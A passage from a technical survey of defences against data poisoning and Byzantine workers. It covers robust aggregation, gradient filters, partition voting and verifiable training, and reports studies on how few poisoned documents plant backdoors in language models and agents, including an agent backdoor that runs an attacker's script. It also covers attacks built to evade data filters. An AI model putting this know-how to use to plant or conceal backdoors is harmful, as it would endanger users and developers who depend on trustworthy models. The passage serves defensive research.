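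| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02 | No guarantee | 0.08 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 4 | 1.27 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The proof for noisy gradients with momentum multiplies every bound by a further 15, which doesn't affect the comparison.

The trimmed mean's proven ρ² contains a factor of nine times the number of honest workers (or of parameters, if there are fewer), so at a fixed δ its guarantee gets worse as more workers join. Comparing the orders alone leaves out this factor and makes the trimmed mean look nearly as good as the mean at δ = 0.1. The coefficient that Allouah and colleagues derived for the trimmed mean gives a better bound, 0.84 × ξ² in this case, which doesn't grow with the number of workers. However, when few workers are corrupt, this bound shrinks only in proportion to δ, whereas the mean's error shrinks in proportion to δ².

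### When every honest worker is an outlier

An artificial example shows why the trimmed mean does so badly. Suppose ten workers each hold images of a different digit, and each digit has bright pixels that are black in all the others. Nine workers are honest, and the tenth labels its 9s as 0s. All the weights start at zero, so the model initially gives every class a probability of 0.1.

For the weight that links a pixel in the 3s, with brightness 1, to class 3, the worker with the 3s reports −0.9. Everyone else, including the poisoner, reports 0 because the pixel is black in their images. The honest average is −0.1 and the plain mean is −0.09, so the model learns the 3s slightly more slowly than it should. The trimmed mean discards the −0.9 as the smallest value and returns 0. It does the same at every other weight, where one worker again differs from the rest, so the model learns nothing.

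The poisoner's labels affect only what the model learns about the pixels in the 9s. The model learns to call 9s 0s, but no aggregation rule could have prevented this, because nobody else has any 9s. Real digits share many pixels, so the contrast between the two rules is less extreme in practice.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using ten workers, one of them a poisoner. Under static flipping, the poisoner changed each label b to 9 − b. Under dynamic flipping, it gave each image the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. The workers' data were identically distributed, moderately different, or divided so that each worker held one class.

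When each worker held one class, the mean was the most accurate rule for all three models under both attacks, although it was less accurate than training without an attack. It generally stayed ahead with two or three poisoners. On identically distributed data, the mean was visibly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression. This fits the theory, because ξ is small for such data while A is not. For the two networks, most rules came close to the attack-free accuracy on identically distributed data.

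A larger set of runs with the two-layer network varied the heterogeneity and the share of the poisoner's labels that were wrong. The parameter β controls how evenly each class is spread over the workers, and smaller values mean greater heterogeneity. LFighter is a defence against label flipping that groups the workers' gradients into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned. The table shows test accuracy.

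| β | Poisoner's labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | All | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.1 | None | 94% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| 0.1 | All | 83% | 81% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.01 | None | 95% | 80% | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.01 | All | 85% | 73% | 83% | 77% | 82% |

At β = 0.01, the mean beat the trimmed mean by 12 percentage points under attack, but it led by 14 without one. Flipping all the poisoner's labels lowered the mean's score by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5. The mean won because it kept honest information that the trimmed mean discarded, so calling it "more robust" overstates the result.

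At β = 0.1 with every label flipped, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points. At β = 0.05, LFighter's accuracy even rose from 86% with clean labels to 94% with all the poisoner's labels flipped, probably because it always discards somebody, and a blatant attack makes the poisoner the obvious choice.

Other researchers' tests point both ways:

- *FedReason* (2026) includes a test with three corrupted workers out of ten. Under label flipping, plain averaging reached 79% accuracy, the median and the trimmed mean 71% to 72%, and Krum 53%. When the corrupted workers reversed their gradients instead, averaging did no better than guessing, while the three robust rules reached 51% to 57%.
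- In *Cost-TrustFL* (2025), 30% of 90 workers randomly permuted their labels on CIFAR-10. Averaging fell from 89% to 68%, and the trimmed mean only from 90% to 79%. The data were moderately heterogeneous (a parameter of 0.5 on the same kind of scale as β), and the theory doesn't favour the mean there.
- *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) shows how the trimmed mean deteriorates under label flipping as the corrupted share rises. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy fell from 73% with a tenth of workers corrupted to 51% with four tenths. On more heterogeneous data it fell from 62% to 43%.

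### Workers without a server

The case for averaging can be stronger when workers exchange models directly with their neighbours. If one participant in ten is a poisoner, an honest worker may combine models from only three participants, one of whom is the poisoner. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that when data are very heterogeneous, the lowest error that a class of robust rules including the trimmed mean can achieve depends on the largest share of poisoners any honest worker faces among the participants whose models it combines. The error of a suitably weighted mean depends on the share in the whole network, because every participant's influence eventually spreads to all the others.

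With shares of a third and a tenth, squaring makes the robust rules' error about 11 times larger. Their guarantee may also disappear if honest workers can reach one another only through the poisoner. Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, in a sparse network where the honest workers stayed connected to one another. The poisoner supplied up to a third of the models that an honest worker combined. The weighted mean was the most accurate rule when each worker held ten classes of its own, but robust rules did better when the data were identically distributed.

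### Does this contradict the case for Byzantine defences?

Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that a Byzantine defence has the best possible order of error even if attackers can only poison data. Their poisoners may choose any data, so both A and the error of the plain mean are unbounded. Peng and colleagues limit what the poisoners can do, which bounds the mean's error.

The lower bounds also differ in form, with one growing with f/n and the other with its square, because the papers measure heterogeneity differently. The 2024 optimality result limits the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean, ζ². Under that limit, f unusual workers can be about ζ√(n/f) away from the rest. Substituting this distance for ξ turns δ²ξ² into (f/n) × ζ², which is the same order as the other bound.

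Both kinds of defence can therefore be order-optimal on suitable problems, because order-optimality ignores constant factors. FABA's guarantee in the table above has the same order as the mean's when δ is small, but is still eight times worse at δ = 0.1.

Averaging may also have an advantage on unseen data. For convex losses, poisoners don't make it less stable. The unlimited optimisation error that Boudou and colleagues warn of can't occur in softmax regression with bounded inputs and a fixed list of labels.

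### Labels chosen to do the most harm

Changing every 0 to a 9 is a crude attack. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) presents one that chooses its labels again in every round. The attacker sees the model and the gradients, controls some of the examples and may change a limited number of their labels.

Write g_k for the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class k. Changing the label of x from y to c lowers the dot product between that example's gradient and the honest gradient by

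(g_c − g_y)·x

The attacker calculates this for every example and class, then makes the changes with the largest values. For softmax regression with plain averaging, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice within the budget opposes the honest gradient more in that round. They don't prove that this choice does the most damage over a whole training run.

These label changes did substantially more harm than the same number of random ones on identically distributed MNIST and CIFAR-10 data, and the harm was visible with only 5% of all labels changed. The poisoned gradients were at most 3% longer than honest ones on average, so a cap on length would hardly affect them. For the same total number of changes, the attack tended to work better when there were more examples to choose from. Someone who breaks into a labelling tool and alters a few labels from each annotator could therefore do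 more harm than an annotator who mislabels everything.

This attack stays within the limits that Peng and colleagues proved for any choice of labels, but a limited disturbance can still be harmful. For inputs of length one, changing 5% of the labels shifts the average gradient in softmax regression by at most 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. That shift may matter little at the start of training, but it can cancel the honest gradient once training has reduced that gradient to the same length.

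The same label changes also damaged two-layer networks trained with robust rules (the median or the trimmed mean), almost as much as Little Is Enough, an attack that sends false gradients. But the trimmed mean discarded only the top and bottom 10% of values, while the attacks corrupted between 5% and 45%, so most of these tests went beyond what that rule could be expected to withstand.

### What a defender must know before relying on the mean

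How well the theory applies depends mainly on who controls the inputs. It fits well when a company hands out images and annotators pick labels from a fixed list. It fits ordinary federated learning less well, because a participant who can relabel a photograph can usually alter it too, and the server has access to neither the photograph nor its label.

In softmax regression, limiting the length of inputs limits A even when attackers can change the inputs, because no example's gradient is longer than √2 × ‖x‖. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an all-white MNIST image has length 28, compared with about 9 for a typical digit, so the limit on A could be three times as large and the bound on the error nine times as large. For neural networks, requiring valid pixel values is not enough. Bouaziz and colleagues made training collapse with images that met this requirement.

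The defender also needs to know how much of each class an attacker could hold, because an attacker with a small share of all the data can still hold most of a rare class. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an attack that relabelled drawings of circles as donuts while a server fine-tuned a model by plain averaging. The attack had little effect unless it relabelled most of the circles, because averaging roughly minimises the loss on everyone's pooled data. Backdoor attacks, which also add a trigger to the images, didn't follow this pattern.

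Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the disturbance is comparable to the heterogeneity. A server can't measure either quantity directly without knowing who is honest. If it has some trusted examples, it can compare rules on them or use them during training. For example, FLTrust gives more weight to reports that agree with a gradient computed on a small trusted dataset. Under label flipping, it reached 86% in the *FedReason* test and 83% in the *Cost-TrustFL* test, better than the mean and the trimmed mean in both.

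When 10% to 30% of workers are corrupted, as in these experiments, the case for averaging depends on attackers being able to change only labels and not send false gradients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found averaging adequate, but at far lower shares of corrupted workers.

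## Gradient defences when one organisation holds all the data

Many companies gather their training data and compute every gradient themselves, so no outside worker can send them a false one. Their data may still contain poison, but they can defend against it with Byzantine methods by treating each example as a worker. The gradient of the training loss is the average of the examples' gradients, and a poisoned example adds one bad vector to that average. A rule that withstands b arbitrary vectors among m therefore also withstands b poisoned examples among m. This direction of the equivalence needs none of the 2022 theorem's conditions. Under the 2024 paper's bound for central training, no algorithm can guarantee a training-loss error of lower order than (b/m) × σ²/μ.

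### Estimating each gradient robustly

*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same idea through robust statistics, where estimating an average from a contaminated sample is an old problem. The paper points out that the gradient a trainer wants is an average over the whole population of honest examples. In its model, each example has a probability ε of coming from a distribution that the attacker chooses.

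A trimmed mean works poorly when there are many parameters because it treats each coordinate separately. An attacker who shifts each of a million coordinates by 0.02 moves the estimate by a distance of 20. Prasad and colleagues use an estimator that searches for the direction of the shift, which it can find because the bad gradients inflate the variance there. A few bad gradients can move the average much only if they lie far from the honest ones. Suppose the honest gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction and 1% of the examples are bad. To move the average by 1, the bad gradients must lie about 100 away, which raises the variance in that direction to about 100.

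The estimator works as follows:

1. Discard gradients that are grossly far from the rest.
2. Find the directions in which the remaining gradients vary most, and split the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half.
3. In the low-variance half, take the plain average, since bad gradients can't have moved it much.
4. Repeat the procedure in the high-variance half until only one dimension is left, where a robust estimate is easy.

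Gradient descent then uses this estimate at every step. For strongly convex losses, Prasad and colleagues prove that it tolerates inexact gradients. Suppose the estimate's error is never more than α times the distance to the best model, plus β. If α is small enough compared with the curvature, then after t steps the distance to the best model is at most

c^t × (starting distance) + β/(1 − c)

for some c below 1. In linear regression with unlimited data, the distance that remains is of order √(ε log d) times the size of the noise, so the number of parameters d hardly matters. But the share of poison must stay below a constant divided by K² log d, where K is the condition number. A problem with K = 10 tolerates a hundredth as much poison as one with K = 1.

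In simulated regressions with 10% contamination, the error of ordinary least squares and several robust alternatives grew with the number of parameters, while the new method's error did not. Prasad and colleagues also used the method to reconstruct photographs of faces partly covered by random blocks. Its typical pixel error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

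### Filtering after training

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) filters out examples between rounds of training instead of estimating a robust gradient at every step. It first trains a model in the usual way. It then computes every example's gradient at the finished model, subtracts the average gradient from each, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. Each example's score is the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction. If the scores add up to more than a set limit, Sever draws a random threshold, removes the examples that score above it, and trains again. It stops when a round removes no examples.

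This works because the gradients of all the examples sum to zero once training has converged. If poison has moved the model away from the honest optimum, the honest gradients don't sum to zero, so the poisoned ones must offset them. When 1% of the examples are poisoned, their average gradient must be 99 times as long as the honest average and point the opposite way.

If the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever returns, with probability at least 9/10, a model where the average honest gradient has length of order σ√ε, plus any error in the underlying training. This holds even if the loss isn't convex. For strongly convex losses, the excess loss is of order εσ²/μ. The 2024 bound for central training has the same form, but its σ² is the variance summed over all directions, whereas Sever's is the largest variance in any single direction. Sever's guarantee can therefore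 be much stronger when the model has many parameters.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a spam filter and on a model that predicts how drug molecules affect proteins.

| Task | Bad examples | Error without them | Error with Sever | Error with other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, test error | 1% | 3% | 7.4% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug activity, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

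### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A third method keeps every example in the data but limits how much each one can influence the model. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured the gradients of poisoned images. In one test they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses, labelled the results as dresses, and added 100 of them to 10,800 ordinary images. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed in different directions. The difference in length was greater when the model had already learned the clean images, because clean gradients shrink as a model learns.

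They therefore proposed "gradient shaping", or limiting both differences. They tested it with a training method from privacy research that shortens each example's gradient to a set length C if it is longer, averages the results and adds random noise. In a batch of B examples, one example can then directly change the parameters by at most γC/B per step.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, gradient shaping halved the damage from randomly flipped labels. It also stopped an attack that used one poisoned example to make the model misclassify a chosen image. When the attacker could use several poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them to succeed than it did without gradient shaping. The method did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic.

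### The cost for large models

Sever needs a table of gradients with a row for each example and a column for each parameter. If a company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter language model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) with 10,000 examples, the table has 80 trillion entries and takes up 160 terabytes at two bytes per entry. The company could recompute gradients instead of storing them, but Sever may also have to train the model several times, which is infeasible for pretraining, the initial training of a large model.

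The theory fits large models poorly too. Diakonikolas and colleagues' proof that honest data are likely to meet Sever's conditions requires the number of examples to grow at least in proportion to d/ε. Developers often train language models on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model has more parameters than training documents if the average document is longer than 20 tokens.

Researchers still examine individual gradients but have given up the guarantees. *GradSentry* (2026) filters poisoned examples out of fine-tuning data. A language model stores its weights in matrices, so each example's gradient is also a matrix. GradSentry measures whether this matrix is concentrated in a few patterns or spread over many, using a sample of its entries to save computation. It judges each example on its own, unlike Sever, which looks for outliers in a group. *Evolving Safety Landscape of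 Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists Sever among the defences applied during training.

### Examples, accounts or websites

All guarantees of this kind hold only if the share of bad units is below some limit, so the trainer has to decide what counts as a unit. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts contribute ten examples each, and 20 fake accounts contribute 500 each. Half of the examples are fake, so no rule that treats examples as workers can guarantee anything. Only 2% of the accounts are fake, though, so the problem is much easier for Hoang's approach, which averages within each source and then combines the sources robustly.

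Averaging gradients within each account also reduces noise. Let σ² be the variance of gradients within an account and ζ² the variance between accounts, and suppose every account supplies s examples. If every example in a share δ of the accounts is bad, the squared error of a good robust rule is of order δ(σ² + ζ²) when the units are examples and δ(σ²/s + ζ²) when they are accounts. If the attacker instead places one bad example in each of many accounts, the same number of bad examples can contaminate s times as many accounts. Grouping by account then increases the error to order δ(σ² + sζ²).

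Fake accounts undermine any limit on the share of bad accounts. In the example above, an attacker who opens another 980 accounts controls half of the total. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a fake account as an example of how poison gets into a dataset.

Setting up a website costs more than setting up an account, but not always much more. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) repeats an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. The dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the images, so an attacker can take over lapsed addresses and change what they show.

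Attackers can also write on websites they don't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* studies poison that an attacker posts in public discussions. If a defence treats each website as one worker, a single such comment makes the whole site a bad worker, even though nearly all of its text is clean. By one published estimate, an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that language models learn from, so a trainer who counted by website would have to treat all of Wikipedia as corrupt.

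### Why gradient filters can miss backdoors

The guarantees above limit the average loss on honest data, which a backdoor barely affects. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, a loss of 10 on every triggered input adds only 0.00001 to the average. If no honest training example contains the trigger, the backdoor needn't add anything to the honest training loss.

Sever can miss a backdoor because it detects poisoned examples by their conflict with honest data. A large enough network can fit both the honest and the poisoned examples, so all their gradients are close to zero at the finished model and the poisoned ones don't stand out. Sever's theorem still holds, because the model performs as well on honest data as the theorem guarantees.

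A filter that runs at every step has a better chance of catching poisoned examples, since their gradients are larger until the model learns them. But a rare poisoned example barely changes the variance unless its gradient is extreme. If one example in a batch of 1,000 is poisoned, its gradient must lie about 32 standard deviations from the honest average to double the variance in that direction.

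### Counting poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. A backdoored model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

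They scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data and trained 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size. It was no weaker on the largest model, even though 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest, a difference of about 22 times.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the study tested only three numbers of poisoned documents. The minimum lies between 100 and 250 and could still vary with model size within that range. The larger models were also trained on more data, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The results were similar, so dilution alone made little difference over that fourfold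 range.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. A hundredfold increase in clean data again had little effect.

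A simple spam filter shows how the same number of poisoned examples can work on both small and large datasets. Suppose the filter has a separate weight for every word, and an attacker submits messages that contain a made-up word and are labelled "not spam". Each of these messages moves the made-up word's weight a little. Honest messages never contain the word, so their gradients for that weight are exactly zero. After one pass through the data, the weight has moved about as far with a million honest messages as with a thousand. In a neural network, honest examples do change the weights that a backdoor uses, but apparently not enough for the attacker to need many more poisoned examples.

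### Why fractions mislead

If the attacker always adds 250 documents, the bound (b/m) × σ²/μ shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Collecting more data therefore protects the model's average loss, but it does not protect the model against the backdoor.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became, on average, at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of ε. They prove that this power should normally be 2 for smooth losses with a well-defined minimum, because the parameters move in proportion to ε and the loss is flat at its minimum. The measured power wasn't a whole number, which they attribute to rare examples that account for much of what a model learns. For this kind of harm, the natural measure of poisoning is the fraction of the data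 that is corrupted. The study didn't measure backdoors.

For backdoors, later work supports measuring poison by the number of examples rather than their proportion, but finds that the number needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to one of its tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common with about 1,000 or more. The proportion still mattered for secrecy, because without enough clean examples the agent misbehaved even without the trigger.

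More clean data may help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can strengthen the poison's effect. Its experiments include some with 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the training settings. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of poisoned models, where the two models in each pair differed only in learning rate. All 16 successful attacks were on models trained at the higher rate. A dataset therefore has no single number of poisoned examples that is safe for every way of training on it.

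### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Anthropic, which ran the pretraining study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Developers normally train a language model further before releasing it, and such training removed some of these backdoors. When Souly and colleagues taught a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, its backdoor, which switched its output to German, almost disappeared.

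Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor that did survive later training. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent would download and run a script that the attacker controlled. The most effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command to do this.

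The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". The figure was 11% when the trigger was a string of rare characters. It was 1.4% in a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents. This backdoor evidently needs far more than 250 documents to be reliable, although an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

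Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, and Hu and colleagues expect the same of the biggest commercial models. But the evidence on size is mixed. *Computational Propaganda* tested models poisoned to prefer one of two competing entities without any trigger. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and models about 11 and 20 times larger kept less than 15%. A rare trigger may survive because ordinary fine-tuning data seldom contain it, whereas the same data can easily change a general preference.

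### Removing suspicious data

Data sanitisation removes anomalous examples before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) offered a way to test such filters for linear classifiers. The method searches for the most harmful poison that would pass the filter, then either certifies that the damage is limited or produces a working attack. Diakonikolas and colleagues object that the filter the paper analysed fails when examples have many features.

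*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks designed to evade data filters. They got past common filters, including ones that look for examples far from their neighbours or with a high training loss. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed against them. A filter's success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

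Filters for text have also done badly:

- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. Most versions found no poison at all, and the best one missed more than half of it.
- *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) removed the half of the training examples with the highest loss. This caught 48% of the poison, about what removing examples at random would have done. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, and the model already knew how to refuse, so these examples didn't have an unusually high loss.

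Searching the training data for the secret prompt and response doesn't help against Bouaziz and colleagues' *Winter Soldier* method, because neither appears there.

### Voting between separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned examples without trying to identify them. It assigns each training example to one of k subsets, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, then trains a separate classifier on each subset and combines their predictions by vote. An inserted example goes into one subset, so it can change only one vote.

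Suppose 1,000 classifiers, each trained on a separate subset of the data, vote on a picture, with 700 choosing "cat" and 300 choosing "dog". Each changed vote reduces the lead of 400 by two, so an attacker needs to add at least 200 poisoned examples to change the answer. This minimum doesn't depend on the examples' gradients or the size of the dataset. An attacker who alters an existing example instead of adding one can affect two subsets, because this amounts to deleting one example and inserting another.

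The certificate's limit is on the number of poisoned examples, which suits backdoors better than a limit on their fraction. It also applies to each input separately instead of to an average over inputs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate covers backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data. The certificate for the triggered picture then guarantees that poisoned examples up to the limit can't change the correct answer.

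The certificate's strength depends on how well a classifier can learn from a small subset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to learn, the same guarantee held against nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by letting each subset contribute to several classifiers.

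There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least q clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/q poisoned ones. Voting would reach this limit, up to a constant factor, if its classifiers learned from as few examples as possible. The conjecture is unproven in general.

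A trainer worried about bad accounts could assign whole accounts, rather than individual examples, to subsets. The certificate would then hold for up to some number of bad accounts. Fake accounts would still undermine it, because each one could change a vote.

Splitting the training data among models that vote is impractical for large language models, because each model would get too little data. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models. If they shared 260 billion tokens, each would get about 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 500 times as many parameters.

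Developers of agents can also check what a model does after training. Hu and colleagues recommend screening commands before they run and limiting an agent's permissions, since a backdoored agent must eventually issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger. The detection system in *SilentCall* caught every malicious tool call in a test of about 10,000 cases and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones.

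## What checking the computation does and does not prevent

When outside workers compute the gradients, the server can require proof that each worker followed the training procedure. A corrupted worker can still choose bad data and compute its gradient correctly, so even a perfect proof only limits a Byzantine worker to data poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a poisoner would pass such a test, because it can hand over its whole dataset and show that it performed every calculation as expected. Verification therefore helps only to the extent that false gradients can do more harm than poisoned data.

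### Separate checks on data, gradients and inputs

| Check | What it stops | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The worker fixed its data before training | Changing the data in response to the model or to other workers' reports | Choose harmful data in advance |
| The gradient follows from the data | Sending vectors that the data could not produce | Choose the data |
| The inputs lie in an allowed range | Using extreme examples, such as images with impossible pixel values | Use harmful examples within the range |

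Keeping a worker's data fixed does not help by itself, because the worker could ignore the data and send any vector. Checking only the gradient computation still lets the worker make up new data in every round, as the poisoner did in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments.

The server also has to control which examples a worker uses in each round. Suppose a worker's fixed dataset contains equal numbers of examples with gradients of 1 and −1. If the worker picks its own mini-batches, it can report either value in any round, almost as if it had never fixed its data. The server can prevent this by announcing a random seed after the worker has fixed its data and requiring the worker to use that seed to choose its mini-batches.

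### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), the statement is that a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. A worker could prove a single gradient in much the same way, using the building blocks that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*:

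1. The worker commits to its dataset by publishing a short fingerprint of it. If the worker later changes an example, the data no longer match the fingerprint.
2. It rewrites the gradient calculation as equations between whole numbers, using remainders after division by a large prime.
3. For matrix multiplications, it uses the sumcheck protocol, where random challenges reduce a claim about a long sum to a claim about one point. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.
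4. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, it proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.
5. The server checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the data.

The table method can also enforce an input range. The worker proves, without revealing the image, that every pixel value appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then proved fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. On one data-centre graphics processor, proving a step on a single example took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model to 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter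 model. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds.

Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Much of the overhead comes from the intermediate values, all of which the proof must cover. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

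*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports lower proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step on 2,048 tokens, though Xia and colleagues list its model size as unreported. Producing the proofs for 10,000 steps would take two to four days, and a laptop could then check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds.

Training all of a model's parameters is harder to prove. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say it takes too much computation to be practical for models of this kind, and cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image network. They instead prove a finished model's test score. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test inputs. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This test could expose a model that performs badly overall, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger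 the auditor doesn't know, and it can't show which worker caused the damage.

### Trusted hardware and random recomputation

A worker can also run the gradient code in a protected area of a chip, which signs a statement identifying the program and its output. The program must also check the data's fingerprint, or the chip's owner could feed it different data in every round. Xia and colleagues describe this method as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's vendor and in the protected area's design.

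Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that such hardware is a poor basis for agreements between countries because only a few vendors control it. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. These objections matter less to a group of hospitals that already trusts its chip supplier.

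Checking gradients by recomputing them requires neither special chips nor elaborate proofs. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov et al., 2022) describes a protocol in which randomly chosen participants repeat other participants' gradient calculations, and the group expels anyone whose result doesn't match. All the participants can use the same public dataset, with random seeds determining which examples each one receives. A participant then has no data of its own to poison, and the remaining danger is poison already in the shared dataset. In federated learning, whoever repeats a calculation would have to see the other participant's private data.

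Random checks catch workers that cheat often much more reliably than those that cheat rarely. If the verifier checks each step with probability p, a worker that falsifies k steps escapes with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, a worker that cheats 500 times escapes less than 1% of the time, but one that cheats once escapes 99% of the time. Under plain averaging, one false gradient is enough to wreck the model. Random checks therefore work best alongside a limit on how much each gradient can move the model, so that a worker has to cheat many times to do serious harm.

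In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system of this kind to show which data a trainer used. It records a hash of each batch and fingerprints of the model before and after every step, then replays a random sample of steps. On a 2-billion-parameter language model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. To keep the overhead that low, the system relies on an obfuscated program running on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or modify it. A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption, but would be slower.

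Recomputation also has to allow for differences that don't come from cheating, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders and so round differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to control these differences so that an auditor can retrain the model and compare the results. If the final models differ, a binary search finds the step where they diverged, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 steps. However, the auditor has to repeat the whole training run.

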